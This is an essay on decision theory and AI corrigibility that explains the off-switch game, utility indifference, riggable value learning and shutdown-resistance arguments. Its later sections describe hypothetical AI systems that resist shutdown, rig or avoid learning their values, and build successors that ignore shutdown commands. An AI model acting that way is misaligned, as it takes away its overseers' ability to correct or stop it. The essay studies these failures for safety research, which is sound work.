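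If he doesn't pay, he thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he pays, he always pays on seeing red, so a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second. The lights must then be red both times or green followed by red. If both are red, the second adds no information and the chance of torture is 90 per cent. If the first was green, he couldn't rig the second, so the two genuine signals cancel out and the chance is 50 per cent. Since he can't tell which sequence he is in, his estimate is between 50 and 90 per cent. Under EDT he should pay, although the coin has already landed, no later decision depends on what he believes, and paying only makes the signal less informative.

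The case depends on how someone should reason when he has lost track of time, which is controversial. On one view, seeing red tells John only that at least one of the lights is red, so paying does not improve his estimate. Isaacs and Levinstein also concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly reverse EDT's advice, though they doubt such requirements for the standard reason that sometimes no option passes. They report Ahmed's reply that an agent is objectionably like an ostrich only if she manipulates her own beliefs directly, for example with a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because the agent knows that taking it would not be evidence that things are fine.

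Like John, an EDT smoke-lover rejects something useful because of what accepting it would indicate about a settled fact. Like the agent in Optional Newcomb, it also affects a later choice. But agents in Optional Newcomb who pay not to look in the box leave with more money, while a smoke-lover that rejects access loses a cigarette worth 10 without keeping the hunter away.

Maher shows in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* that CDT can also advise against a free observation, if making the observation is a symptom of something that matters to a later choice. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz likewise limits the problem to cases where the act of learning is itself evidence about facts it doesn't influence.

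Suppose half of a population carry a gene, and carriers ask for the weather forecast 100 times as often as other people. A CDT agent will soon be offered a bet that pays 10 if she has the gene and loses 90 if she does not. If she asks for the forecast, she will become 99 per cent sure that she has the gene and take the bet, expecting to gain about 9. But when deciding whether to ask, she gives the gene a probability of one half, and she doesn't adjust this for asking because asking can't cause her to have the gene. She therefore values the bet at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and refuses a free forecast to prevent herself from betting. If she could bind herself not to bet, she would have no objection to the forecast, which fits Maher's finding that the problem disappears for agents who control their future choices.

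### Deferring to someone who knows

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on keeping AI systems under human control, studies a machine much like the averaging robot. The machine wants to maximise a person's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three options. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

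If she knows U and acts on it, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore scores E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is Good's inequality with two actions, one of which always yields 0. Write G for the average gain, counting losses as zero, and L for the average loss, counting gains as zero. The machine's expected utility is G − L if it acts and G if it waits. The advantage of waiting over the better of its other two options is then

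G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

The advantage is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could either help or harm, no matter how confident it is that the action is good.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob assigns equal probability to every value the hotel might have for her between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. In a second version, the range is −10 to 90. The probability Rob assigns to her wanting the hotel is then 90 per cent, and asking is only slightly better than booking at once, at 40.5 against 40.

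The same formula applies to the smoking robots. For an averaging robot, smoking instead of abstaining gains 10 with probability n and loses 1 with probability 1 − n, so G is 10n and L is 1 − n. The smaller of the two is the value of access found earlier. A successor with utility access corresponds to Alice, and the robot's own utility function corresponds to her preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also explain when the incentive to wait disappears. If the machine treats the person's pressing the switch as unrelated to U, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and of being off, so it can't exceed the better of the two. The self-ignorant robots see their successors as this machine sees the person. A CDT smoke-lover is like a machine that is sure an action is worth 10 and expects a random interruption half the time, so it would lose 5 by waiting.

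### When the adviser makes mistakes

Real people fall somewhere between a perfect adviser and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who sometimes makes the wrong decision, mostly when little is at stake. She lets the machine act with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a small β means that she nearly always chooses correctly and a very large one means that she might as well toss a coin. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

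σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which she becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because she tends to overrule it when it is wrong, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The machine has more incentive to wait if it is less certain about U. It has less incentive if she is less reliable, which is why a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

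Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the person is the only source of information in their game. A machine with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error, which it considers typically unrealistic. It finds that the machine's choice still depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and the person's irrationality.

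Even a perfectly rational adviser may not be worth consulting every time if she lacks information that the machine has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants a machine to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. New code crashes version 1.0, for a payoff of −5. For the other cases, suppose that code on the matching version is worth 2 and old code on version 2.0 is worth −1. If the machine always asks, she can't tell which code it has, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 0.25 on average. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she knows when asked that the code is new. She can then refuse exactly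 when it would crash her computer, and the average rises to 0.75.

### Neth's objection

Neth argues that the off-switch result cannot guarantee that a machine will defer, even when the person has all the relevant information. His simplest argument uses the second hotel. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability ε, whichever answer is right. Asking then scores

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε,

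which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

When the machine's best guess is to act, deferring is better only if ε is below L / (G + L). We can apply this condition to all three examples.

| Example | G | L | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect adviser | Deferring is better if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
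| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 30.8% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Averaging robot, smoking rather than abstaining | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 9.1% |

An averaging robot should therefore hand its decision to a successor only if the successor reads the robot's utility function correctly more than ten times in eleven. If the successor reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time, access is worth −0.6.

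This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem is about learning, and deferring to Alice also takes away Rob's option of ignoring her answer. If Rob could hear the answer and then do as it liked, listening would never make it worse off. With an error rate of 2 per cent, though, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls the remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort", since a machine that hears an objection and carries on is not under anyone's control.

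Alice's answer can mislead even when the microphone works, because she might lie or be wrong about what she wants. The smoking robots are an extreme case of the second problem. Suppose a machine asked a self-ignorant EDT robot whether to give it a cigarette, and the robot chose its answer the way it chooses whether to smoke. Smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers would both nearly always say no. The machine would learn almost nothing about the robot's values and, if the two types were equally likely, would do better to hand over a cigarette without asking. Letting someone decide is a good substitute for consulting her utility function only if her decisions reflect it.

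Neth agrees that Rob can reasonably refuse to defer to an adviser he considers unreliable, provided his initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers who couldn't write down people's preferences correctly could rely on the machine to ask. If deferring depends on the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth also doubts that designers could have the machine assume people never misrepresent their preferences, because it would then do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

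Neth also argues that a machine may not value learning at all. Some theories of choice allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or to have beliefs too vague to express as precise probabilities. Agents with either attitude sometimes prefer to avoid free information, and designers might want a machine to share these attitudes because many people have them. Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and hardware can fail, so a sensible machine would assign some probability to updating wrongly. Even a tiny probability of this makes rejecting free information the better choice in some situation.

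These arguments show that deference isn't guaranteed, but not that it would be rare. In the second hotel example, Rob refuses to ask only because it expects to gain at most half a unit out of 40 by asking. In the first, it would still ask an adviser who was wrong a quarter of the time. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading answers are too common to assume failures would be very rare. The danger is greatest when the machine is confident and mistaken, because it then expects almost no benefit from asking the question that would correct it.

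## When an agent unsure of its values would rewrite itself

A robot can also create a successor by changing its own program. Whether it would want to depends on how it values the future, even if it knows its utility function perfectly.

### Three ways to value the future

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. In a variant, it chooses its next policy directly. Each utility function assigns the history so far a number from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up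 these numbers, discounting later steps by a factor γ below 1.

Write uₜ for the agent's utility function at step t, and hₖ for the history up to the end of step k. An agent choosing at step t can value the future in three ways:

hedonistic: E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ)]  
ignorant: E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ)], as if its present policy chose all its later actions  
realistic: E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ)], where the policy it has at each later step chooses the action.

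A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but an ignorant agent overlooks how rewriting itself will change what it does.

Before deciding whether to smoke, a smoke-lover that knows its type can give itself a new utility function under which every outcome is worth +10. The new function would give it no reason to smoke, but even if it then abstains, the hunter still comes.

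| How the smoke-lover values the future | Keeps its utility function | Rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | −90 | +10 |
| Ignorant | −90 | −90 |
| Realistic | −90 | −100 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each row. A hedonistic agent gets the highest possible score, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), by adopting a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent gives the same score to any two plans that differ only in how it rewrites itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that do equally well by its original utility function, because adopting a worse policy for later would lower its score now.

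For example, a chess program might find a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would do this and stop trying to win, but a realistic program wouldn't, because its future self would play worse chess.

The result for realistic agents covers only the situations that the agent actually reaches, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. It does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board to make itself appear to be winning, since this leaves its utility function intact. The result also requires that the agent's beliefs about the world not depend on how it rewrites itself. A smoking robot that uses EDT does not meet this condition, because its choice of rewrite can be evidence about its type and so about the hunter.

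Keeping one's goals isn't always desirable either. If the designers wrote down the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. And if it was supposed to learn its values by replacing one utility function with another, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

### Three rewrites for an uncertain agent

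The last problem depends on what an agent with several candidate utility functions counts as its present one. In one example, an averaging robot belongs to a population where one robot in five is a smoke-lover. Before deciding whether to smoke, it can rewrite itself to follow the utility function it thinks most probable, make the weighted average its only utility function, or add a link to look up its true utility function, at a penalty of c.

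| Rewrite | What the robot then does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smokes | −18.8 |
| Follows its best guess | Abstains | −20 |
| Follows the weighted average | Smokes | −18.8 |
| Keeps a link to its true utility function | Smokes only if it is a smoke-lover | −18 − c |

Rewriting itself to follow its best guess about its values loses the robot 1.2 units here. The robot is probably a non-smoke-lover, but acting on that guess ignores how much more a smoke-lover has at stake. This rewrite can never raise the robot's score, because the robot could already have taken whatever action the guess leads to.

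Making the weighted average the robot's only utility function changes nothing, because the robot already uses that average, V, to rank its options, including opportunities to learn. The weights in V depend on the complete history.

Adding the link gains 0.8 − c, the value of access found earlier minus the link's cost. The same reasoning holds for any set of candidate utility functions, so an averaging agent adds the link whenever the value of the information exceeds c. A self-ignorant robot would score the link the same way it scores a successor with utility access, and would make the same mistakes.

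It is easy to confuse V with an average whose weights never change. Suppose that smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers are equally common, and that a robot fixes both weights at one half for good. Smoking is then worth −95.5 if the hunter comes and +4.5 if he doesn't, whatever the robot learns about its type. Smoking without looking scores −45.5, as before. With the link, the robot smokes only if the hunter is coming, which scores

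0.5 × (−95.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −47.75.

This robot would give up as much as 2.25 units to remove a link that an averaging robot would value at half a unit. It is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. Because it judges its future choices by its current weights, it turns itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Even an agent that uses V correctly has less reason to keep the link as it becomes surer of its values. A robot that is 99 per cent sure that it is a smoke-lover values the link at only 0.01. If maintaining the link used up 0.02 of value, the robot would remove it. A robot also has no use for a link that has stopped working, even if the robot still gives each type a probability of one half. It acts on the average.

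This is a small version of the argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the argument against the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The group hopes that uncertainty about people's preferences will make machines defer to them.

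Arbital describes an AI that starts with three candidate utility functions and believes that people know which is right. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the first must be wrong. That leaves two candidates, equally probable. To add our own numbers, suppose that a compromise between the two is worth 5 under either. If the AI shuts down, people will reach an outcome worth 6 under the right function, whereas the AI could reach one worth 10 if it knew which function was right. Since it doesn't know, shutting down is better than compromising, and the AI lets people shut it down even though they are worse than it is at getting results.

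This changes if the AI can avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then act on that one. This plan scores 10 minus whatever the AI loses by learning, so the AI prefers it to shutting down as long as that loss is less than 4. The AI resists shutdown now because it expects to know enough later, even if it hasn't learned anything yet.

Trying to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the right utility function by watching people would remove its reason to defer. It deferred only because it expected people to behave differently depending on which function was right, and if they do, it can learn by watching them. If it couldn't learn any more, it would act on a fixed weighted average of the candidate utility functions, like any agent with a single utility function. Arbital illustrates this with an AI that thinks the right goal is either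 paperclips or staples. It could fill half the universe with each, which would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

How much this matters depends on what values the AI would end up learning. If they would be the right ones, people lose little when it stops deferring, and Arbital accepts that building such an AI would largely solve the problem. But an AI's learning rule might be wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an AI that is sure it should maximise people's "internal satisfaction" but unsure how. It would willingly find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

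Arbital suggests that a solution might resemble the Death in Damascus problem. The AI would have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its values would be wrong, even after taking this belief into account, unless it concluded that it should shut down. Nobody has worked out how to give an AI such a belief.

### Cake or Death

A link to the true utility function is also less useful if the agent can influence what it will find there. For example, in Stuart Armstrong's *Cake, or death!*, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions. One assigns 1 for each cake the agent makes, and the other assigns 1 for each death it causes. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer which is better without losing any utility, and it will then do whatever the programmer recommends.

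If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because they score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake would score only 0.5. A naive agent uses its present weights to score asking. If the answer is "cake", it will make a cake, which it now values at 0.5. If the answer is "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask. The robot with fixed weights makes the same mistake.

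A corrected agent values each result by whichever utility function turns out to be right. Asking then scores an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent works out in advance that the programmer will say "cake". Asking will lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it can stay uncertain and cause three deaths, which still score 1.5, so it avoids asking.

Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action should predictably change how probable each utility function is. For every action a and utility function u,

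E[P(u is right) after a] = P(u is right).

The agent breaks this rule, because asking is certain to raise the probability of "cake" from one half to one, while not asking leaves it at one half. A commenter made the related point that if the agent knows what the programmer would say, it seems it should already believe that cake is right. It avoids this conclusion only because Armstrong's formula describes possible worlds by what actually happens in them, and in a world where the agent doesn't ask, the programmer never answers. If the description also includes what would happen if the agent asked, the problem seems to disappear.

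An agent may have subtler options than refusing to ask, such as choosing whom to ask. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, the world contains 100 people called Harry who would say "cake" and one Gertrude who would say "death". With the payoffs above, the agent gets 1 if it asks a Harry and 3 if it finds Gertrude. *Proper value learning through indifference* adds that an agent could alter its learning process, perhaps just by changing the order in which it considers evidence. Its programmers would find such a rewrite hard to notice, because the agent might understand the process better than they do.

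### Learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that rule out this sort of manipulation. The paper uses "reward function" for the function that the agent is learning. Here, μ denotes an environment, h a complete history, π a policy and U a candidate utility function.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles how probable each utility function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

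P(U | h) = Σ P(U | μ) · P(μ | h).

It is unriggable if the agent can't change, on average, the mixture of utility functions that it will end up with. At every point in the history, the expected value of

Σ P(U | h) · U

must be the same for every policy π. Otherwise, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking either one leads to each goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. The child can still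 influence it, because when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on whom it asks.

If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick its own values by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the child's utility by 1 whatever it ends up wanting, the child asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues show that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if the utility functions are suitably relabelled.

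An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win. It still has an even chance of wanting either colour to win, so the process is unriggable. But deliberately losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the change and does so. In *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, Armstrong had looked for a stronger condition that also covers statements such as "the right task is the hard one", so that an agent can't gain by avoiding evidence for them.

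Armstrong and colleagues placed a simulated agent between money and a stethoscope, each one square away. Each move subtracted 0.1 from its score. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to go to the money without asking either of them. By the agent's own mixed values, this scored 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the values either parent would have given it, going to the money scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

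Their remedy is to have the agent learn what it would have been told under some fixed policy, instead of what it is actually told. They compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the utility function someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that function. If it must maximise whatever function the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the function itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, a note it writes itself is no evidence of the right answer. In the experiments, the fixed policy was to go to the mother. When she was certain to say "banker", the agent with the remedy went straight to the money and scored 9.9, while the ordinary agent went to ask her first and scored 9.5.

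The factory fixed the smoking robots' types before the robots did anything, as with the envelope from an hour ago, so a link to a robot's true utility function is uninfluenceable. But suppose an averaging robot takes its values from the factory's register when it decides whether to smoke, and can edit that register. The hunter has his own list and doesn't notice the edit. If the robot is equally likely to be either type, reading the entry without changing it scores −45 on average. Listing itself as a smoke-lover and smoking scores 10 − 50 = −40. The robot would therefore give up as much as 5 units to edit the entry, even though a non-smoke-lover would only end up smoking a cigarette it didn't want.

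The remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants to correct an agent later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Successors that accept correction

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must let them change it or switch it off, must not deceive them, and should repair broken safety measures or report that they are broken. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents, so any successor it builds must also be corrigible. Otherwise it could obey every order to shut down while a successor continued its work.

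Soares and colleagues reject penalising an agent for building successors without shutdown buttons, because the agent would still have a reason to want such successors and would look for one that the penalty didn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

They try instead to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, using a technique that Armstrong devised. Let N be the utility function for normal operation and S one that rewards shutting down safely. The agent that takes action a gets

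N if nobody presses the button  
S + f(a) if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]. This adjustment makes both cases equally good in expectation, so the agent gains nothing by making it more or less likely that someone presses the button.

But the adjustment also compensates the agent for building successors that nobody can stop. Their example is an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines obey a shutdown command takes a little extra work, worth 1 unit.

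| | Machines obey the command | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| N, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| S, if somebody presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment, f | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent prefers machines that ignore the command, however likely it is that someone will press the button. Making S worse wouldn't help, because the adjustment would increase by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any amount of N to keep its successors corrigible.

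The same formula leads to a mistake like the EDT smoke-lover's. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. Watching the toss scores 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the score rises to 10, because the coin always lands heads in the cases where the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues compare this to EDT and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They consider the problem of successors harder. An agent that protected its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

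Researchers have since made stronger claims, though some leave successors aside. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for example, covers only how agents treat shutdown requests, not the preservation of safety measures. By contrast, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to make almost any goal corrigible without making the agent perform worse. The agent can refuse updates to its goal without penalty. It is rewarded immediately for each action, based on its own prediction of how well the action would turn out if it refused updates, and it gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting them.

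Suppose an agent scores 10 by going directly to a target and refusing to shut down on the way, or 9 by first making a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Under the new goal, the direct route scores 10 + δ if the agent accepts shutdown, and the detour scores at most 9 + δ, so the agent takes the direct route and lets people stop it. If disabling the signal didn't lower the score, the agent would have no reason to avoid it, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that disabling it lowers the score at least slightly.

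Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an agent reason to create only agents with recursively corrigible goals. An extension of the method is meant to pass corrigibility on in this way. It assumes that we know which actions would create agents without such goals, but leaves open how to identify those actions.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It weights them so that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked goal. Nayebi first proves that this works for a single decision, which involves no successors. He then extends the guarantee to agents that make many decisions and create copies of themselves, and proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the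 agent has learned its goals slightly wrong.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all the requirements of Soares and colleagues for every agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. This doesn't seem to rule out Hudson's method, in which the agent considers only its immediate reward. Both approaches still need some assurance about what a successor will do, but Nayebi shows that if an attacker can modify an agent in any way, no procedure can determine in every case whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. An efficient randomised test can, however, check whether the agent is safe over a fixed number of steps.
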